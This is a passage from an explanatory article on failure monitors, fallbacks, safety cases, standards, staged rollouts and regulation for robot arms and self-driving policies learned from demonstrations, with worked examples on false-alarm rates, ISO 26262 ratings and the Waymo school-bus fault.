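SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did everything right until it dropped the cup at the end. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the detector so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. The training also favors scores that stay low before their sharpest rise and high after it. On new simulated tasks, the detector's balanced accuracy was 83% with OpenVLA and 89% with π0, compared with 78% and 80% for the better version of SAFE.

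Many detectors still perform worse on new tasks. In one set of cube-handling tasks on a real robot, the better version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 99% on familiar tasks and 80% on new ones. Park and colleagues' detector fell from 97% to 91%.

### Do the robot's plans agree, and is it making progress?

A robot that uses action chunking often plans further ahead than it executes. If it plans 50 steps, carries out 25 and then plans again, the second half of the old plan should roughly match the first half of the new one. Seligmann and colleagues measure how much these halves differ and divide the difference by how much the robot is moving, because a one-centimetre change matters more during slow, precise work. They average the result over time so that one sensible change of plan doesn't set off an alarm.

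They combine this check with a second score, which measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data. The consistency check detects jerky, erratic motion well, while the second score is better when the robot keeps repeating a failed action. Together, the two slow the policy by about 2% or less. STAC, an earlier consistency check, compares many sampled plans instead of one. Liu and colleagues found that it took 224 milliseconds per check, compared with 67 for the policy itself.

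Combining the scores doesn't always help. On a kitchen task with the π0.5 model, Seligmann and colleagues found that the consistency check scored 0.99, the feature score 0.62 and the combination 0.74, where 1 means detecting every failure without a false alarm. When either score can raise the alarm, the weaker one adds its false alarms.

Both scores can miss a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing, for example by stopping too early or ignoring its instruction. The policy that learned to place a cup according to its colour and a blue towel might well look consistent and familiar while moving the cup to the wrong side of the table.

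A progress check tests whether the task is advancing. The simplest is a timer that raises an alarm if, say, a 20-second task has taken 40 seconds. A more ambitious version shows the video to a vision-language model. When Huang and colleagues tried this with a general-purpose model and no extra training, it detected only about a fifth of the failures from either camera and raised false alarms in 12% to 16% of successful runs. The video monitor that Park and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 71% but took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with a thousandth of a second for their own detector.

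### Predicting what an action will do

Huang and colleagues trained a world model on successful demonstrations and used it to score how poorly each short stretch of video matched the movements the policy had just commanded. If the policy commands the gripper to lift a needle but the needle stays on the table, the score rises.

With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. With the fixed camera, it detected only 46.2%, probably because small slips are hard to see from a distance. Removing the commanded actions from the wrist-camera model lowered detection to 83.4%. The monitor also did better on failures the researchers caused deliberately (98.7%) than on those that occurred naturally (87.8%), so testing mostly on staged failures may overstate how well a monitor will work in service.

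That monitor needs the result of an action, whereas Liu and colleagues designed ReAP to give a warning before the robot moves. They first train a detector to recognize failure in camera images. A second network takes the current image features and the planned actions, and predicts the features after those actions. The detector scores both the current and predicted features, and either score can raise an alarm.

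ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80% both in four simulated settings and on three real tasks (folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes). The prediction added about 14 milliseconds per decision. In one simulated setting, swapping the planned actions for those from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 76% to 67%, which shows that the predictor uses the plan. The alarms had no effect on the robot in the real tests, so those tests didn't measure how many failures an early warning would have prevented.

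### Can a vision-language model judge whether a task succeeded?

Some systems use a vision-language model to check whether each attempt succeeded, and try again if it reports a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, averaged 77% balanced accuracy, so it misjudged about one attempt in four. Newer models may do better.

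The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. None exceeded 60% on these assembly tasks. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, which is the more dangerous error for a monitor. Cropping the video to the important area raised the best model's balanced accuracy by about two percentage points.

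Models trained specifically to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general-purpose ones. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reported in *Guardian* that their model was 77% to 86% accurate on three sets of real attempts. In the FailBench test, its balanced accuracy averaged 63%. It scored 85% on a set that its developers had made by the same method as its training data, but 50% on a set of ordinary bin-picking attempts. Developers should test a failure-detection model on failures from their own robot before they rely on it.

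### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Take a robot that fails in 1 run in 1,000, with a monitor that detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. Over 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failed runs | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 successful runs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

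About 2% of the alarms (95 of 5,090) are real. A robot that handles 1,000 cups a day would have about 50 false alarms for each real failure. If every alarm stops the robot for 30 seconds, it loses 25 minutes a day, which may be acceptable, but a person who has to answer the alarms may stop taking them seriously.

Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many failures. In Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera test, four-fifths of the runs failed, so 306 of the 308 alarms were real. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, under 4% of alarms would be real.

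The false-alarm rate in the example would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Conformal calibration at that rate needs over 1,000 successful runs, and the higher threshold would probably miss more failures. Recent studies set much looser limits. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over target false-alarm rates of 5% to 25%, and Park and colleagues over 15% to 25%. Their accuracy figures therefore don't show how many failures the detectors would find at a false-alarm rate low enough for a busy warehouse.

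### How early does an alarm have to come?

An alarm is useful only if

time from alarm to harm > time to choose a response + time to carry it out.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop. Each second of delay before braking adds 20 metres, so if a person needs five seconds to understand the situation and take over, the car needs another 100 metres. An alarm 40 metres before a stopped lorry could therefore prevent the crash if the car brakes immediately, but not if it waits for the driver.

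Robot arms can have even less time, since a cup dropped from one metre hits the floor in 0.45 seconds. Huang and colleagues' monitor raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, among the failures it detected from the wrist camera. On the real robot, the average delay ranged from 0.07 seconds when the gripper lost hold of tissue to 1.7 seconds when the camera image froze.

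Researchers often report detection time as a fraction of the run. ReAP's average was about 0.4 in simulation, counting missed failures as 1. In a 20-second task, that is 8 seconds after the start, but it doesn't show how long remained before something broke. Early alarms can also be unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' tests with π0, a method called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm 16% of the way into failed runs on average, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%, compared with 50% for a monitor that sounds an alarm at the start of every run.

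### Choosing a fallback

Stopping is a good response for an arm above an empty table, but it is less safe for an arm holding a hot pan over someone's hand or a surgical robot with a needle in tissue. Cutting the power may make a gripper drop its load unless it is designed to stay closed. On a freeway, slowing down and pulling onto the shoulder may be safer than stopping in the lane. But the car must detect the shoulder and the traffic beside it to do this, and it may be unable to if blinded cameras triggered the alarm.

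Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ForkCast*, tested whether a robot can choose its own repair. Their world model predicts the result of three options: continuing, moving the camera and planning again from the new view, or reaching again for the object's current position. The robot then takes the option with the best predicted progress. Wen and colleagues compared this with making the same repair on a fixed schedule, using 30 simulated runs per condition:

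| Response | No disturbance | Object slips | View blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 53% | 10% | 17% |
| Scheduled camera move | 37% | 10% | 23% |
| Scheduled new reach | 70% | 33% | 10% |
| ForkCast's choice | 77% | 33% | 27% |
| Best choice, found by trying every option | 83% | 37% | 27% |

The wrong fallback can be worse than none. Moving the camera lowered success when nothing was wrong, and reaching again lowered success when the robot couldn't see the object properly. A false alarm can therefore cause a failure if it triggers an unsuitable fallback.

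ForkCast raised success across the two disturbances from 13% to 30%, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because each method had only 60 runs. Even making the best choice at every step succeeded in only 32% of disturbed runs, so better repairs would help more than better predictions. Each prediction took about 1.4 seconds, not counting the time to move the camera, which is far too slow to catch a falling cup, though quick enough to correct a misplaced block.

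Calling a person works best when the machine can wait safely. A warehouse operator can study a picture of a jammed bin for a minute before guiding the arm, but a driver has to look up, work out what the car has missed and act while it is still moving. In some crashes, Tesla's visibility warnings came only immediately before impact, which left little time to respond. Even when a Waymo car was stationary, its remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus. Besides time, the person needs to see the relevant evidence, including what happened before the alarm.

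Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by matching the response to the risk. A robot arm might slow down or take another look when the score is slightly unusual, and put down its load and call for help when the score is very high.

### What rule-based safety layers can guarantee

A rule-based safety layer checks the policy's commands against fixed limits, whatever the reason for a bad command. For a robot arm, it might cap speed and force or keep the gripper out of an area where people stand. For a car, it might brake when the gap ahead is too short. A common form of the rule for following another vehicle is

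minimum gap = v × t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

where v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and b its braking rate, while u and B are the speed and hardest braking rate of the vehicle ahead. With both vehicles at 20 metres per second, a half-second reaction and braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum is 10 + 33.3 − 25, or about 18 metres.

If those numbers are right and the car keeps that gap, it won't hit the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. But if worn tyres reduce the car's braking rate to 4, it needs 35 metres, and the gap set by the rule is too short. The rule also can't respond to a vehicle that the sensors miss, and another driver can cut in and take up the gap. It doesn't help against a vehicle coming from the side either, as the NeuroNCAP tests showed with a simple braking rule.

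Limits on a robot arm also prevent only some failures. A speed limit reduces the force of a collision, and a boundary can keep the arm away from a worker if the controller measures the arm's position correctly and stops it in time. Neither ensures that the cup ends up on the shelf. Tighter limits also make the machine slower or leave it stuck, so developers have to trade safety against usefulness.

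A rule and a learned monitor protect best when they don't share a weakness. If the monitor misses 5% of dangerous failures and the rule independently misses 10%, only 0.5% get past both. But if both depend on one camera, mud on the lens can make them fail together. A separate radar for emergency braking, or a force sensor in the robot's wrist, makes that less likely.

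## What should a developer have to show before release?

Somebody has to decide whether monitors, speed limits and thousands of test runs are enough reason to think a policy is safe. A safety case is a document for making that decision. It sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as aerospace and rail rely on safety cases, but end-to-end driving is less advanced. Guan and colleagues found that its public evidence still consists mainly of benchmark results, not safety certificates that would support a release.

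### A safety case for a robot arm

Suppose a developer has trained an arm by behavior cloning to put cups on a shelf. The developer might claim, "Behind its fence at this customer's site, the arm will injure nobody and will drop at most one rigid cup in 1,000." This claim gives a critic much more to test than "The robot is safe" because it names a place, a type of object and a failure rate.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe a method called Assurance 2.0 that also requires the developer to write down defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn the argument. The developer has to answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the arm, part of the case might look like this:

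| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm injures nobody | Nobody can reach it while it moves | Opening the gate stopped the motors in every test | A cleaner can reach in through the gap for the conveyor |
| It drops at most 1 cup in 1,000 | The trials resemble the job | 3,000 trials without a drop | Every trial used the same lamp and one batch of cups |
| The trial results still apply | The customer runs the software that the developer tested | A record of the installed version | The developer retrained the policy after the trials |
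| Drops in service will come to light | A camera counts them | The camera's count matched a count by hand | Some cups crack without falling |

The developer could address the doubt about the lamp by running more trials under the customer's lighting, or by narrowing the claim to one kind of lamp. The first claim does not depend on the policy, because the fence and the gate switch protect people whatever the arm does. If the customer wants the fence removed, the developer has to show how the policy behaves near a person, which is much harder.

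Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, note that engineers sometimes write a safety case to document decisions they have already made. Such a case is unlikely to uncover a problem. The defeaters are most useful while the developer can still collect more data or change the design.

Some robotics researchers propose narrower claims for imitation-trained policies. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) defines an "execution guarantee", under which a policy that starts within a certain set of situations achieves the highest success rate it can. A policy could meet this guarantee with a success rate too low for the job, so the developer would still have to state the rate. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) argues that nobody should release an imitation-trained policy without assurance that it will complete its task. Its method learns a safety score for each combination of situation and action, and treats combinations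 that score above zero as safe. This classification is only as reliable as the learned scores. Both papers define safety largely as completing the task, which wouldn't rule out a movement that succeeds but passes too close to someone's face.

### Patterns for a car that takes instructions

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote reusable templates for arguing that a vision-language-action driving model is safe. They tried the templates on SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator and accepts instructions in words. An instruction such as "reverse" adds a hazard that older driving systems didn't have, because the model may obey it even when a pedestrian is behind the car.

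Their method starts with a hazard analysis. They listed five functions SimLingo has to perform, such as interpreting the camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. For each situation, they asked what would happen if one of the functions failed, how severe and how likely the result would be, and whether anyone could still control it. They then set a safety goal for each of the most serious hazards.

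The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use under stated conditions. The model drives in CARLA, in closed loop, with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The part of the argument about instructions uses two templates, one for showing that the model rejects dangerous instructions in each driving situation and one for showing that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Hazard analysis normally covers only dangerous events, so Yu and colleagues added a list of safe instructions and their expected results.

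A developer filling in the first template for "reverse" might simulate the same scene with and without a pedestrian behind the car, using several wordings of the instruction. The same wording can be safe in one scene and dangerous in the other, so the developer has to label each pair of instruction and scene. The template doesn't specify how many runs are enough.

The two patterns cover instructions but not the demonstrations the model learned from. A fuller case for an imitation-trained model would need a branch arguing that the demonstrations cover the driving situations, that the expert relied only on what the camera can see, and that the model can correct its own small errors. Because the top claim applies only to CARLA, a developer would also need new evidence for almost every branch before putting the model on a road.

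### What do the standards ask for?

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. Five matter most here:

| Standard | What it asks of the developer | Where a policy learned from demonstrations strains it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Control hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems | The policy can steer into a lorry while every component works as designed |
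| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Find and reduce dangerous behavior that occurs without a malfunction | Nobody wrote the policy's rules, so engineers can't read them to see what will trigger a failure |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Set safety requirements for AI components and link them to requirements for the data | "Drive like these people" is hard to break down into separate requirements |
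| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Make a safety case for the whole product and keep checking it in service | Retraining can undermine evidence throughout the case |
| ISO 10218 (industrial robots) | Assess the risks of the robot and its installation, then use guards, stops and limits on speed and force | The robot's movements are not fixed in advance |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard for severity (S, from 1 to 3 for hazards that can injure), exposure (E, from 1 to 4) and controllability (C, from 1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table. The levels in it match the sum of the three ratings. If S + E + C is 10, the hazard gets level D, which requires the strictest development process. Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A, and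 lower sums require only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault can make a car swerve into oncoming traffic, with S = 3 and E = 4. If a driver could normally correct the swerve, C is 2 and the hazard gets level C. Without a driver, C would rise to 3 and the level to D. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard defines controllability by the driver's reactions, so it can't apply directly to a driverless car. They propose measuring how reliably the car switches to its fallback, and comparing the fallback its designers claim with the one that tests support in each set of conditions. For example, a car designed to pull onto the shoulder can't do so on a bridge that has no shoulder.

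Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how a hazard can get a low rating under ISO 26262 and still need further assessment. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. On an ordinary road close to a motorway, the system gets its position wrong and offers hands-off driving. The hazard is rated 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability, a total of 6, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not prevent it.

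They suggest limiting the system to one such mistake in ten hours of driving and, as an example of an overall target, at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours is 1,000 kilometres, so a system at the mistake limit would meet the overall target only if no more than one mistake in 1,000 led to an undesired event. The developer would need separate evidence for that, such as tests of how quickly drivers notice the mistakes.

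ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. The developer must remedy and test known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. If a blue towel makes a robot ignore its instruction, the standard calls this a triggering condition, and it stays unknown until somebody moves the towel. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, automate part of this search for mobile robots. One language model on a laptop proposes difficult arrangements of obstacles, a second criticizes them, and a simulator runs them. The results guide the next proposals and go into the safety case as evidence. Hodge and colleagues also note that ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what a developer must achieve but not how.

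UL 4600 calls for measurements in service that show whether each claim still holds, such as the number of drops per 1,000 cups for the cup robot. ISO 10218 is the hardest to apply to a general-purpose policy, because the risk assessment has to include whatever the robot is holding, and the robot may pick up a knife that nobody listed. Developers can deal with part of this problem by keeping the stops and force limits in a separate controller that the policy can't override.

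### Checking the demonstrations

In imitation learning, the recorded demonstrations are both the training data and the closest thing to a specification, so a safety case has to show that they are adequate. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats the range of situations in the demonstrations as the basic limit on what behavior cloning can learn. The project's developers started with a tiny set of demonstrations and moved to systematically generated, verified routes.

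A developer can check coverage by dividing the operational design domain into combinations of conditions and manoeuvres. For example, four types of road, three kinds of weather, two light levels and five manoeuvres make 120 combinations. If a combination has few or no recordings, the developer can collect more or exclude it from the domain. Even when every combination is covered, the data can lack recoveries, so the developer needs to count these separately. The data can also contain misleading cues. To check for these, the developer can train a small network to guess the instruction from the background alone. If it does much better than chance, the policy could learn the same shortcut.

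Labels can be wrong in ways that are harder to spot than a mistyped instruction. If the recorder stores steering commands 0.2 seconds late, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will have each command matched to a position four metres too far along the road. If a machine disturbs the expert's action, the recorder must also store the action the expert intended. It must also store whether each attempt succeeded, or training may treat a dropped cup as a good example.

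The developer should also know who gave the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues adapt a checklist from manufacturing that covers materials, methods, machines, people, environment and measurement. Applied to demonstrations, it would cover which cameras recorded them, what instructions the operators had and how the company paid them. Operators paid per finished demonstration may rush, and the policy will copy them. Testing the policy on recordings from drivers outside the training data can show whether it has learned one group's habits. If a program gave the demonstrations, the record should include its version and the inputs it received.

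ISO/PAS 8800 calls for links in both directions between safety requirements and data requirements. A requirement to stay stopped for a loading school bus might lead to a requirement for recordings of long waits, with cars approaching the bus from the front and from behind, and in low sun. If the links also extend to each recording, a developer who discovers that one driver regularly rolled through stop signs can find that driver's recordings and every model trained on them.

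### Releasing in stages

Before release, a regression test compares an update with the version in service on the same scenes. A developer could reject any update that fails a scene the current version passes if someone might be hurt in that scene, and allow a small number of new failures elsewhere, such as stopping too far from the kerb. Chen and colleagues list several other steps for changing a system already in service, including assessing what the change affects, verifying the system again and updating the safety case. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a modified AI system needs approval again before it returns to service.

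The next step can be silent running, also called shadow mode. The new policy receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, while a human driver or the old software controls the car. This tests the policy on real roads without putting anyone at extra risk. But it is still an open-loop test, so it can't show whether small steering errors would build up. It can also produce far too much data to review. If the policy's plan differs from the actual driving once every ten miles, a fleet that covers two million miles a week produces 200,000 disagreements in that time, and engineers have to choose which ones to study.

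In a staged rollout, the policy next takes control of a few vehicles with safety drivers, then a small share of the fleet, then all of it. The operational design domain can also start small, limited to dry weather and slow streets. The car must be able to enforce those limits, for instance by detecting rain. A small stage mainly reveals common faults. If a fault causes one incident per million miles, a stage of 100,000 miles has about a 90% chance of missing it.

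The developer should decide what will stop the rollout before it begins, when there is less pressure to explain away bad results. A single event should be enough if it is as serious as passing a loading school bus. For minor events, the developer needs a limit based on how often they normally occur. Suppose the current version has a minor collision every 500,000 miles and the new one will drive a million miles in this stage. An equally good version would have two on average, so a rule that stops the rollout at five would stop it by mistake about 5% of the time. A version that collided twice as often would reach five only about 37% of the time. Lowering the limit to four would catch about 57% of such versions but stop about 14% of equally good ones.

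A developer might run a new version on a robot arm for one shift at one workstation, then for a week, then at several workstations. Going back to the old version is fairly easy if the developer has kept it ready to install.

### Which checks could have caught the school-bus fault?

Engineers could have identified the update's risk without running a test by listing every feature that relied on Waymo's new prediction method. The list would have included the feature that keeps cars from blocking buses, giving them a reason to test that feature in closed loop beside a loading bus.

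Silent running would also have had a good chance of catching the fault, even though it is an open-loop test. The car was already standing still when it made a single wrong decision, so no errors had to build up first. Waymo could have run the new software silently while the old software waited correctly at a school-bus stop, or replayed recordings of earlier stops. The new version would probably have planned to drive on at some of these stops. Engineers would have noticed only if they had checked school-bus stops specifically.

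A staged rollout would have been less dependable. The fault led to about one citation per 1.3 million miles. If Waymo had put the release on 5% of a fleet that drove two million miles a week, it would have expected one citation in 13 weeks. A four-week stage would have had about a 26% chance of producing at least one, although there were probably more events than citations. The small stage would still have exposed fewer children than a full release.

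A strict stopping rule would have limited the harm even if every earlier check had failed. Restoring the previous release doesn't require knowing the cause, so Waymo could have started when it detected the first event on 22 September 2025. If the rollback had taken 13 days, as installing the fix later did, the whole fleet would have been running the old software by early October, about six weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix. The old release may also have had faults, so Waymo would have had to weigh those against the danger to children.

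### What the law requires

Most of the laws that would make developers prove a system is safe before release have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US federal vehicle safety standards and recalls | In force |
| US federal standards for automated driving ability | Planned |
| California's permits for testing and deployment | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Awaiting the end of an objection period in late January 2027 |
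| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the main approval scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| EU approval rules for automated driving systems | In force since 2022 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which cover features such as brakes and crash protection but not how well software drives. NHTSA doesn't approve a driving policy before release, though it can act afterwards if it finds a defect. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The US Department of Transportation promised the first such standards in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September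 2026). It has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*).

Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. But if the tests are fixed and published, a developer can train a policy to pass them without improving how it drives elsewhere. Varying the scenes would make this harder, but manufacturers would be less certain whether a vehicle would pass. NHTSA is also considering a broader approach. In October it submitted an outline to a UN working group with possible chapters on safety cases, work zones and driverless deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

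In California, a developer needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy. Carrying passengers also requires approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can restrict a permit when it finds a danger, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. Since July 2026, state law has let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

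The new UN rules come closest to requiring the kind of case described here. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test methods, data recording and continuous monitoring in service, and the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. A UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, but they are not yet binding. United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the UN agreement behind it object within six months, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date. The United States does not belong to that agreement but takes part in a separate one, under which the forum adopted a parallel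 technical regulation that each country has to put into its own law.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to that parallel regulation, which took about ten years to draft. The rules cover Level 3 and above (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), so they leave out supervised systems such as Tesla's. They rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs). Draft guidance lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the comparison with a competent and careful driver, and doesn't favour any single method (GlobalAutoRegs). This flexibility is practical because driving differs between countries, but it also lets companies choose a favourable benchmark unless the assessor objects.

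Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes parts of Regulation 185 that require a manufacturer to set targets for covering the operational design domain and its boundaries. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this requirement. Assessors will look at simulation, track and road tests together. In October, the European Commission proposed several additions, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs). Such a plan could require companies to keep an earlier software version ready to restore.

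A 2022 EU rule requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes it an offence for a company to withhold certain safety information from the government. Until the Act's main scheme starts, services depend on interim arrangements. The government said in 2025 that it would allow pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026, but Wayve's London rides still had a licensed driver when they began that September.

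The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers robots and will replace a 2006 directive, requires an independent assessment when machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the robot's arm. A policy that only places cups may fall outside that requirement if a conventional controller handles the safety stops. The developer would still have to assess the risks, but could often do so without an outside body.

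### Should experience come before proof?

Supporters of early release argue that only service can prove a car is safe. Test fleets can't drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure a death rate, and simulators leave out situations that nobody has thought of. People also keep dying in crashes involving cars driven by humans while developers wait.

A made-up example shows when this argument works. Suppose a fleet would replace a billion miles of human driving a year, in which 11 people would otherwise die. If the cars are 20% safer than people, releasing them saves 2.2 lives a year. If they are 50% more dangerous, it adds 5.5 deaths. Release then saves lives on average only if the probability that the cars are safer is above 5.5/(5.5 + 2.2), or about 71%. Even a year of deaths might not show which was true. We would expect about 9 deaths with the safer cars and 16 or 17 with the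 more dangerous ones, but the more dangerous cars would have 12 or fewer by chance about one year in six. The developer therefore needs good evidence before release that the probability is above 71%, and since it profits from the release, somebody independent should check the estimate.

Those who want evidence first also object that bystanders bear a risk they never accepted. Even if total deaths fall, some people may die who would otherwise have lived. Public acceptance matters too. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that driverless trucks face public wariness and litigation as companies move from testing to deployment.

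ISO 21448 allows for both approaches. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. One, positive risk balance, accepts new risks if the overall safety benefit outweighs them, which is essentially the argument for early release. Another requires the developer to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A fleet could pass the first test and fail the second, as Waymo's may have in late 2025. Pausing service near schools at bus times, as Austin's school district asked, would have cost little.

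The case for early release is strongest for things a developer can learn only in service, such as the death rate or a hazard nobody has imagined, and weak for behavior the developer can test beforehand. For example, a developer can easily use a closed track and an empty school bus to check whether a car stays stopped beside a loading bus, so there is little reason to find out on public roads with children nearby.
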